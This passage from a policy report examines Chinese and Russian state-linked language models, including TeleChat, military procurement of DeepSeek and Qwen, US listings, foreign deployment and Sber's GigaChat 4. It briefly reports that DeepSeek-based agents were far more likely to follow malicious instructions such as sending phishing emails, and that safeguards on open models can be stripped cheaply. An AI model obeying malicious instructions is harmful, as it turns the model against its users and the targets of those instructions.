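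The experts created another bottleneck because they are on different chips, and tokens have to travel between them. Links between servers are much slower than links inside one server, but the original method treated them as equally fast. The engineers instead exchanged data between servers first, discarded what each server didn't need, and did the final sorting inside it, which raised throughput by about 15%. They also overlapped this traffic with calculation, which cut its share of total communication time from 30% to 5%.

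Another fix was to separate the programs that monitored the cluster's health from the training, because the two were competing for processor time. This improved performance by 10 to 15% on large clusters. Specialists had taken about seven days to plan how to divide a model among the chips, and new software did it in half a day with almost identical results. These gains were measured against different baselines, so they can't be added together.

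Seventeen of the authors work for Huawei, including Teng Su and Xin Jiang. The PanGu-α paper also lists authors with those two names. If they are the same people, Huawei brought some of the know-how from the public laboratory to the telecom company.

### Results against private Chinese models

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. They are a fair comparison for TeleChat2.5 and its reasoning counterpart, T1, which both followed within months. The scores below come from Wang and colleagues.

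| Test | T1-115B | DeepSeek-R1 | TeleChat2.5-115B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 94.0 | 97.2 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| AlignBench (questions in Chinese, out of 10) | 8.22 | 8.43 | 7.94 | 8.06 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.15 | 83.70 | 80.93 | 86.10 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 83.39 | 88.68 | 83.39 | 77.66 |

DeepSeek's models beat China Telecom's T1 models in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. The smaller T1-35B also trails Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on all four tests. China Telecom instead advertised that T1-115B beat OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o. T1-115B beat o1-mini on all three tests with scores for both, and GPT-4o on three of four, but both OpenAI models were from 2024.

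TeleChat2-115B performed worse than DeepSeek-V3 despite using about twice as much computation in training. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 had a better design, and probably better data and training methods too.

China Telecom claimed that TeleChat3 approached "advanced international levels", but RCR Wireless found no direct comparison with GPT-5 or Claude. KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips* reported that the model lagged the leading American models on key benchmarks.

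China Telecom's newest model, Xing4.1-Preview, seems to have narrowed the gap with private Chinese laboratories. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that the developers limited themselves to 300 billion parameters in total, with 20 billion used for each token. They designed the model around Huawei's Ascend chip, which is strong at multiplying large matrices and weaker at other arithmetic, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). They also borrowed two methods for handling long texts from DeepSeek's published work.

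*国芯训国模，真交卷了* (云, 2026) reports Xing4.1-Preview's November results on SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of benchmarks. The model scored 96.2 on agent tasks, level with a Tencent model and 0.4 points behind the leaders from DeepSeek and Zhipu, and came third in coding with 73.3. These are good results, but the DeepSeek and Zhipu models in the comparison were "Flash" versions, which companies usually make smaller and cheaper than their flagships. The agent scores are also so close to 100 that the test can barely separate the best models.

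Anyone can download Xing4.1-Preview under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A month before its release, the Chinese company iFlytek released a 293-billion-parameter model, also based on domestic computing (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing*). Faisal is therefore wrong to call Xing4.1-Preview the largest open-weight model trained entirely on Chinese technology.

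### The national computing network and AI Huanxin

China has built many AI computing centres, often with local government money. Some have spare capacity while others have queues. In 2022 the central government approved the "East Data, West Computing" plan to distribute computing work more evenly. The plan set up eight regional hubs and encouraged companies to move suitable work to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper.

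Peng Cheng Laboratory's China Computing Net uses software to address the same problem. It connects AI computing centres in different cities, so a researcher can submit a job in one place and run it wherever chips are free.

A network linking distant computing centres is more useful for many separate jobs, such as fine-tuning models or answering users' questions, than for training one large model. Chips that train a single model must exchange results constantly, and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a server. The PanGu-α engineers arranged their work to keep the heaviest traffic inside individual servers. Adding up the capacity of every connected centre would therefore overstate the size of the largest model that China could train.

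The telecom companies supply many of the machines as well as the cables. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026) reported that China Telecom had invited bids for about 5,248 AI servers. If each held eight chips, as in the TeleChat2 cluster, the order would total about 42,000 chips. The tender shows only that China Telecom planned to buy the servers, and Global Times, a state newspaper, presented it as a test of Chinese technology.

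AI Huanxin, whose name means roughly "AI renewal", is a platform meant to give state-owned enterprises shared computing, models and data, so that a steelmaker or power company does not have to build everything itself. China Mobile, the largest of the carriers, leads it under the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees about a hundred of the central government's biggest companies.

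SASAC has more power over these companies than local officials have over most private AI firms, because it assesses their managers' performance. It can therefore push them to use the platform as well as fund it. Under official pressure, many people could register but do little with the platform, so records of daily use would be better evidence of success than the number of registered users. SASAC's companies include China's main arms makers, but their access to a shared platform would not by itself prove military use.

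### The US listing of the Beijing Academy

In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy and about 80 other organisations to the Entity List. It placed the academy in a group that it accused of helping to develop advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers close to China's military industry.

The academy said the decision shocked it and had no factual basis. It described itself as a private non-profit research institution and asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the listing.

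Neither side's public case settles the matter. BIS gave its conclusion without publishing its evidence, as it usually does with such listings. The academy's legal status does not show whether military organisations used its research. A contract, a joint project or a military document that named one of its models would be better evidence.

The listing cannot undo the release of anything the academy has already published. It can make new American chips and controlled software harder for the academy to get, but the academy was already working on software for other suppliers' chips. Its FlagOS system lets developers run the same model on hardware from several makers. 정 (2026) reports in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* that FlagOS now supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers.

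### Whether export controls slowed the work

China began moving to domestic chips before October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the whole country. PanGu-α used Huawei's Ascend chips in 2021. But the United States had already put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, which gave the company a strong reason to develop its own hardware and software. The 2017 plan and the wish for a home market also encouraged this move, so export controls sped up a change that China already wanted.

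China Telecom's history fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues say that TeleAI moved to the Shanghai cluster because it needed more computing power, and they do not mention export controls. But by then China Telecom could not have legally bought thousands more A100s without a US licence. As a state-owned company, it also had political reasons to choose Huawei, and the published record does not show which consideration mattered most.

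Chips designed in China can contain parts made elsewhere. Huawei designed the original Ascend 910, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it until US rules cut off the supply in 2020. The research firm TechInsights later took apart samples of the 910B and 910C and found processor parts made by TSMC. 杨 (2026) reports in *中国电信发布星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview 芯片、框架、训练全流程国产化* that China Telecom describes Xing4.1-Preview's chips, software and training as fully domestic, but this doesn't establish that every part of the chips came from a Chinese factory.

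The switch certainly took extra time, because engineers had to find the weight-decay error, change the firmware and rewrite the communication software. Users of Nvidia's more mature system could have avoided some of this work. But most of the work only has to be done once. TeleAI can use the same fixes for its next model, and other Ascend users can learn from the published report.

A shortage of chips is harder to overcome through engineering. 정 reports that Yan Junjie, the founder of the private company MiniMax, called it the biggest constraint on developing his M4 model, which he gave only 50 points out of 100. Some Chinese companies have assembled large clusters of domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan, for example, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 of them. China Telecom's published training runs, by contrast, stayed at around 8,000 chips from TeleChat2 to Xing4.1-Preview,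 although the newer 910C is considerably more powerful than the 910B.

The controls have therefore probably both limited how much computing Chinese developers could buy and given Huawei customers who had to help it fix its products. But China Telecom used more computing than DeepSeek and got worse results, which suggests that chips aren't to blame for every weakness.

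## How Chinese models reach the armed forces and foreign governments

China's private laboratories generally build better models than its state-owned telecom companies, and military buyers seem to prefer the private models. Since late 2024, units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have asked by name for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other private firms. Many of these models are free to download abroad, so a foreign ministry, a travel company or a criminal can run the same weights as a PLA unit.

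### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of removing the barriers between civilian and military industry so that each can use the other's technology. It became a national priority in 2017, and that year's AI plan called for technology transfers between the two sectors in both directions. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that no Chinese company can refuse when the Communist Party asks for help. The National Intelligence Law, also from 2017, obliges every organisation and citizen to assist with intelligence work.

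The duty is written into law, but Remler's conclusion about refusal is an inference. The law's existence does not show that officials have used it on a particular AI company, and Remler accepts that practical difficulties slow military adoption.

Contracts show more clearly who supplies the military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, analyses 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned enterprises and research institutes with long military ties still led, making up most of the fifteen biggest winners. But close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership. These newer suppliers won 764 contracts between them, or about three each.

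Remler gives a similar share, 70%, for all 1,560 winners in the data, but CSET classified only the 338 repeat winners. It is also unclear whether the fusion policy caused the trend. The PLA may have bought from private firms simply because they had the products it wanted.

### Which models military buyers ask for

The PLA publishes many of its procurement notices online. They are good evidence of what a unit wanted to buy, but they are not evidence that the supplier delivered a working system or that anyone used it in an operation.

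| Date | Models named | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for an office network that staff could adapt locally |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range, where personnel practise attacks on computer systems |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison |
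| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |

McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* is the source for the 2025 notices. The others come from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees also found a cyber range notice dated 10 July. It shares the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" with the March 2025 notice, so the two may concern the same project.

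Every model in the table comes from a private company. China Telecom's TeleChat, PanGu-α and the Beijing Academy's models do not appear in any of these notices. McFaul and Bresnick, who have read thousands of the PLA's AI notices, also say that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories build China's most capable models. The state programme may still help by supplying chips and computing, but the armed forces seem to get their best language models from outside it.

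Zhipu is the private developer with the closest known ties to the state. Remler reports that state-owned enterprises provide much of its revenue. According to IANS, the House committees said that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees concluded, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a channel to each other. They did not say what the visitors discussed, so the channel is an inference from the visits, which are themselves an official assertion.

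These notices are a tiny part of military purchasing. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, found dozens of notices asking for DeepSeek-based tools over six months in 2025, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, and could not verify all of the notices Jamestown found. Qwen appears more often in the House committees' later records. This may be because demand broadened or because the committees searched differently.

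Private contractors can make these sales without DeepSeek's involvement, because they can download its weights, adapt them and install them on a military customer's servers. Jamestown found that such firms had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computing equipment mostly uses Huawei processors.

Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues (2025), a group of Republican committee chairmen in Congress, repeated a State Department official's claim that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official cited more than 150 procurement records and said DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutes. The records would show demand for DeepSeek's models, but the claim of willing support remains an official's assertion until someone publishes a contract or other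 evidence of the services. DeepSeek has not publicly answered the charge, according to Remler.

The sixteen H100s in the May 2025 notice, which are under US export control, could run or fine-tune both of the named models. Training the hypothetical 40-billion-parameter model discussed earlier would take about twelve years on the same chips, so the laboratory almost certainly planned to build on other developers' weights.

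### What military papers and patents add

Military researchers also publish their experiments, some of which used American models. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) drew on more than 80 papers and patents, many of them collected by Jamestown. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, and the new model could run entirely inside military networks.

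Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a social media monitoring system. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not provide commercial access to Claude in China. Beijing rejects US accusations about distillation and says American firms have done similar things.

Other teams distilled models to make them small enough for military equipment. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video after losing contact with their operators. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation. Both are state bodies, so the military builds specialised models itself but looks to private firms for general ones.

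Patents are weaker evidence because an inventor can file one without building a product. According to Remler, Beihang University, an important research partner of the PLA, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. This was an inference, but the Reuters papers have since supported it.

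The military papers are not always reliable about the technology. Jamestown describes one that puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. In Jamestown's account, experts at an artillery academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and recommend the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two have the same number of parameters. The same experts warn that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

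Remler doubts that large models are ready for the battlefield, because they need too much power for most weapons, respond too slowly over a network, and work poorly when signals are jammed or sensors are damaged. He thinks they are good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning. This view is consistent with the notices, many of which concern office work, translation or software.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

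On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of "Chinese military companies". Tencent had been on the list since 2025. The 1260H list, named after a section of a US defence law, covers companies that China's military controls and others that the Pentagon believes contribute to the country's defence industry. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) gives the total as 188 entities, while *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist decision* (Hürriyet Daily News) gives it as 80 companies plus their subsidiaries.

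The Pentagon had posted a very similar list in February and withdrawn it within minutes. *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials objected because that version left out two Chinese memory-chip makers. The June version restored both.

A listing mainly restricts Pentagon purchasing. From 30 June the Pentagon could not sign new contracts with listed companies or subsidiaries they control. *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) adds that from 2027 the restrictions are expected to cover listed companies' products bought through other suppliers. A listing does not require a licence for exports to Alibaba, as the Entity List would, or stop an American company from downloading Qwen. O'Keeffe notes that a listing also serves as a warning to investors and can precede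 tougher trade restrictions.

The Pentagon's stated grounds for listing Alibaba have little to do with AI models. According to Tang, the Pentagon claims that Alibaba is affiliated with SASAC, the body that oversees the central government's biggest companies, and contributes to the defence industry through an affiliation with the industry ministry. Alibaba replied that it has no relationship with SASAC and no military certification. Its petition argued that being regulated by the ministry does not make it an affiliate, since every company in China must comply with the ministry's rules. Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) reports that Baidu and BYD also rejected their listings.

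Alibaba's point about regulators is strong, because the Pentagon's argument about the ministry could apply to almost any company in China. The procurement notices that name Qwen are better evidence of military use, but they do not show that Alibaba took part. The public grounds therefore do not prove that Alibaba itself had a role in military work.

Alibaba sued over its listing in June. In October a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against one consequence of the listing, a ban on the Pentagon doing business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, as Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) reported. The ruling left the listing itself in place. In earlier challenges, the phone maker Xiaomi got a court to overturn its designation under an older law in 2021, while the drone maker DJI lost its case in 2025 and appealed.

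### How the models spread abroad

Chinese models have spread abroad mainly because they are good, cheap and easy to copy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts Qwen's downloads above 700 million. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same files many times.

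War on the Rocks also reports that Chinese models handled 30% of "global AI workloads" at the end of 2025, up from 1% a year earlier. The figure probably describes traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace popular with start-ups, so it would exclude most use of services such as ChatGPT. Remler reports that OpenRouter's three most-used models in early 2026 were all Chinese and that American rivals cost up to 17 times as much.

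A low price per token does not always make a model cheap to use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek-R1 for similar performance.

The Chinese government encourages the spread of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, quotes an instruction in a State Council policy document to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees also assert that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the developers bear heavy losses.

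Beijing also promotes its technology through diplomacy. It exports AI and surveillance systems through its Digital Silk Road programme, and in September 2024 it announced AI workshops for developing countries. Training may make foreign officials more comfortable with Chinese products, but their attendance is not evidence that their ministries adopted those products.

Some state-linked foreign organisations have gone further. Remler reports that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has integrated DeepSeek into its operations, and that Chinese firms including Alibaba and Huawei are partners in Saudi Arabia's NEOM and the Emirati project Smart Dubai. A partnership may involve much less than a working model. The US has also been concerned about an alleged transfer in the other direction, from the Emirati company G42 to Huawei. Russia's Sberbank has used Chinese chips and model designs in its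 own programme.

A government can also build a national or regional model on Chinese weights. In November 2025, AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model, SEA-LION, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The base model takes up about 64 gigabytes, so it fits on a single H100 GPU. Singapore got a strong base model without paying to train it, and could run the resulting model without sending any data to Alibaba.

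### From Qwen's weights to Airbnb's customer support

The House investigation documented one foreign deployment in unusual detail, though the user was a company rather than a government. Alibaba trained Qwen and published the weights. Airbnb, the American rental platform, customised a copy and ran it on US infrastructure to help with customer support. Airbnb told the investigators that it had not paid any Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

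Under this arrangement, customers' questions do not have to go to China. Alibaba cannot read the conversations, raise the price of the existing copy or switch it off.

Some risks remain when a model is run locally, because its developer's choices are still in the weights. CAISI tested this by asking models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measuring how far their answers reflected the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% and its May 2025 update scored 25.7%, compared with 1.4% to 3.6% for American models. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not explain the difference.

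The evidence is thin for Remler's conclusion that Chinese models become more ideological with every generation. It rests on two versions from one developer, and Alibaba's later Qwen3-Next-80B scored only about 14%. A bias on Taiwan would matter more to a foreign ministry that uses the model to summarise the news than to a customer seeking a refund for a holiday flat.

Security flaws in Chinese models could matter to both armed forces and foreign governments. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions, for example by sending phishing emails. This result does not establish how safe Airbnb's system is, because Airbnb uses Qwen. The company would have to test its customised version.

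Airbnb knew which model it had chosen, but a government might buy a system based on Chinese weights without knowing it, because anyone can rename an open-weight model and build it into another product. Remler describes how users of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf noticed Chinese characters in the tools' output and found signs that the underlying models came from Zhipu.

### Direct state use and spread through dependence

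CNAS divides the risks from Chinese models into two "vectors". In the first, the Chinese state uses the models itself. In the second, their spread abroad benefits China even if officials do nothing. Remler applies both to three areas, which gives six kinds of risk.

| Area | Direct use by the Chinese state | Spread and dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical force | Better military planning, weapons and cyber operations | Hostile states and armed groups gain capable models |
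| Information | Censorship, surveillance and influence campaigns | Foreign systems carry the party's views and security flaws |
| Economy and technology | Stronger Chinese industry | Foreign customers come to depend on Chinese suppliers |

Remler reports that leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm, describe a DeepSeek-powered system for building psychological profiles and running influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy's clients included PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. The documents are stronger evidence of military use than procurement notices, because they come from inside a supplier that was already working for the military.

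The second column combines two different problems. An attacker who downloads a model gains a capability at once and may never need the developer again. When a ministry needs continuing help from a supplier, the supplier can threaten to withhold it. The attacker's download is proliferation even if it gives Beijing no influence over the attacker.

There is already evidence of that first problem. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says that attackers breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committee also cites an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits without human help. Removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. In June,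 Remler had predicted that Chinese models might reach this level of cyber capability before the end of the year.

The case for dependence relies more on inference. Remler argues that a start-up can change models with modest effort but a large ministry cannot, because it has trained staff, rewritten its procurement rules and tuned the model on national data. Switching is hard, but Singapore's experience suggests a capable team can manage it. AI Singapore built earlier versions of SEA-LION on American base models from Meta and Google, and could presumably change again.

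Open release also has ordinary commercial and scientific explanations. Luong describes a loop in which wide use helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. Meta and OpenAI have released weights too. Alibaba can give Qwen away while it sells the cloud computing to run it. DeepSeek published the models that made it famous before it took state money. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

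The House committees nevertheless call open release a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence. They cite the State Council's instruction and quote researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These documents show that officials want foreign influence and that some state researchers think the approach ties users to Chinese technology, but not that anyone ordered Alibaba or DeepSeek to publish their weights. The companies probably had their own reasons for doing so, and the government then saw an advantage in supporting them.

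Beijing's leverage over foreign users depends mostly on their access to future models. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A ministry that has downloaded Qwen could keep its copy in either case, but it would lose access to better versions and have to weigh falling behind against the trouble of switching.

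## Russia's Sberbank and the GigaChat models

Russia's main AI developer is its largest bank, Sberbank, which calls itself Sber. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) gives the government's holding as 50% plus one voting share. That makes Sber a state-owned enterprise, and its AI work a clearer case of a state programme than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's. Since 2025 it has given away the weights of its largest models, even though US sanctions cut it off from American chips and customers.

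### How a bank came to lead Russian AI

Sberbank had money, programmers and millions of customers, and its chief executive, German Gref, wanted to turn it into a technology company. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, recalls that in 2016 Gref saw digital business as a way for Russia to rely less on oil and gas. Loren Graham, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, responded that Russia was good at developing technology but always failed to commercialise it. Graham blamed weak property rights and the lack of political competition and an independent legal system.

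President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy, which Sberbank helped to draft, in October 2019. CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), a translation of the strategy, describes the goals for 2024 and 2030 as qualitative, so it is hard to say whether Russia met the 2024 goals. Russia revised the strategy in February 2024. By then, the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed had deepened the country's technological isolation, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

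Sber's first large language models, the ruGPT-3 family of 2020, followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-3 but were much smaller. Their successor, ruGPT-3.5, had 13 billion parameters and became the basis for GigaChat, the chatbot Sber launched in 2023. Gateway House's *The Kremlin* describes how GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT replaced ChatGPT and Western cloud services when these became unavailable in Russia.

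Sber then switched to mixture-of-experts models. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on the company's Russian-language models, cites DeepSeek's earlier work on specialised experts. Sber's flagship models soon grew to several hundred billion parameters.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-20B-A3B | 2024 | 20 billion | 3 billion |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion |
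| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion |
| GigaChat 4, compact version | November 2026 | 37 billion | 4 billion |

Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025) covered GigaChat 3, which came with a much smaller model called Lightning. Sber cut GigaChat's size by 38% for version 3.5 so that customers could run it on less hardware. It then made GigaChat 4 larger than any earlier version.

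### How GigaChat 4 works

Sber presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, its annual conference in Moscow. Antipov (2026) summarises the technical report in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*. In each specialised layer, a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The developers raised the target for initial training from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion.

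If they reached that target, training took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than DeepSeek used for V3, less than China Telecom used for TeleChat2-115B, and about a twentieth of the threshold in the withdrawn US rule. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would have needed nearly five months. In *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026), experts consulted by the business newspaper Vedomosti put the cost of development at 4 to 6 billion roubles, or very roughly $50 to $80 million.

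GigaChat 4 can take in just over a million tokens at once, four times as many as version 3.5. Long texts are expensive for ordinary language models because of attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sber reduced this cost with two kinds of layer:

- Forty-eight layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of "linear attention". Each layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it as tokens arrive, so the work per token stays the same however long the text gets. The drawback is that the summary can lose details.
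- Sixteen layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small, cheap component scores the earlier tokens for relevance, and the full comparison then covers only the best-scoring ones. These layers can recover an exact clause or line of code that the summaries have blurred.

Sber calls this architecture proprietary in a press release on ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). The combination may be Sber's own, but both main parts were already public. Alibaba had already used Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, the same proportion as in GigaChat 4.

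### How much GigaChat owes to DeepSeek

DeepSeek has influenced the GigaChat models since at least 2024. The download page for that year's model, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, is tagged "deepseek", and the files that define the network have DeepSeek in their names. The page for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* lists two efficiency techniques that DeepSeek-V3 also uses, and refers users to DeepSeek's instructions for installing a model of that size.

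This helps to explain a dispute about how much Russian models depend on foreign ones. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) argues that almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models. In *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* (salute-developers), Sber's developers say they trained GigaChat 3 from scratch, "without relying on foreign base weights". Both can be right, since a developer can borrow a network's design and still train its own weights. T-Bank, a private Russian bank, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen, which takes less work than training from scratch.

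The evidence suggests that Sber trained GigaChat 4's weights itself rather than copying them from DeepSeek. GigaChat 4 has a different number of parameters from DeepSeek's models, so it can't simply be a renamed copy. Sber also published the base model and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Outside researchers can use these to follow how the model improved, and a consistent series would be difficult to fake. The checkpoints don't rule out distillation, because the training data could have included text written by DeepSeek's models.

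Sber can therefore train a very large model itself, which few state programmes can do. But it still relied on published work from Chinese laboratories for some of the ideas that made the model affordable.

### Results beside Chinese models

The scores below come from Sber and are given in Antipov, Faisal and the press release. The first four are percentages from separate benchmarks, and each of the last two is Sber's combined score for a type of task.

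| Test | GigaChat 4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 80.89 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra: 64.70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working through a command line) | 71.26 | DeepSeek V4.1: 61.80; GLM-5.3: 71.67; Mistral Large 4: 77.78 |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 35.40 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 74.34 |
| HLE (difficult academic questions) | 23.91 | DeepSeek V4.1: 43.42 |
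| Conversation in Russian | 86 | Qwen 3.5: 82 |
| General tasks | 87 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 87 |

GigaChat 3.5 scored 30.30 on Terminal-Bench. A few months later, version 4 scored more than double that, close to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and ahead of DeepSeek.

The DeepSWE result is more worrying for Sber, because its main selling point for GigaChat 4 is that the model can work alone for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. On long software projects, GigaChat 4 got less than half the score of a DeepSeek model from the cheaper Flash line. Faisal also notes that Sber left out Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, two of the strongest open-weight models. GigaChat 4 is a good model, but a foreign buyer who doesn't particularly need Russian could download a better one from China.

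### What the sanctions did to chip supply

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia in February 2022, and Nvidia stopped selling there the following month. Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by the Atlantic Council. The figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so it overstates the fall by an unknown amount.

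Sber certainly has access to some banned chips. On MERA, a Russian benchmark site, an entry from the GigaChat team lists 32 Nvidia H100s as the hardware for its test. Nvidia began shipping the H100 only after it had left the Russian market, so the team must have obtained the chips through intermediaries or rented them in another country. The entry does not show which, or how many more chips Sber had for training, which would have taken far more than 32.

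Sber still did not have enough chips, and in May 2026 it said it was looking for Chinese ones to power GigaChat. One attraction was that Huawei, already on the Entity List, had less to lose than most companies by selling to a sanctioned bank. But Chinese developers were short of chips themselves, and China Telecom's engineers had to do a great deal of work to train efficiently on Huawei's hardware. Sber would have to do some of the same work, because its published set-up for GigaChat 4 uses Nvidia chips.

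Gateway House describes Russia as having a sovereign AI stack "from chips to foundation models", and mentions a domestic chip called ALTAI. ALTAI is a neuromorphic chip, a type that imitates nerve cells and suits small, low-power devices. It can't replace a cluster of H100s, so the description is wrong for large models.

GigaChat's users need scarce hardware too. At one byte per parameter, the flagship's weights take up 708 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so Sber's example uses two servers. The more precise version, at two bytes per parameter, needs four. The flagship's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell it. The compact model runs on a single H100, which most organisations could afford, but Sber keeps commercial control of it by offering it free only to individuals for non-commercial use.

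### The AI law of 2026

Putin signed Russia's first AI law on 26 July 2026, and its general provisions took effect on 1 September. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) describes a framework of 13 articles that leaves most of the detailed rules to the government. An earlier draft covered the whole AI market, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The final version focuses on large general-purpose models, which must have at least a billion parameters, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

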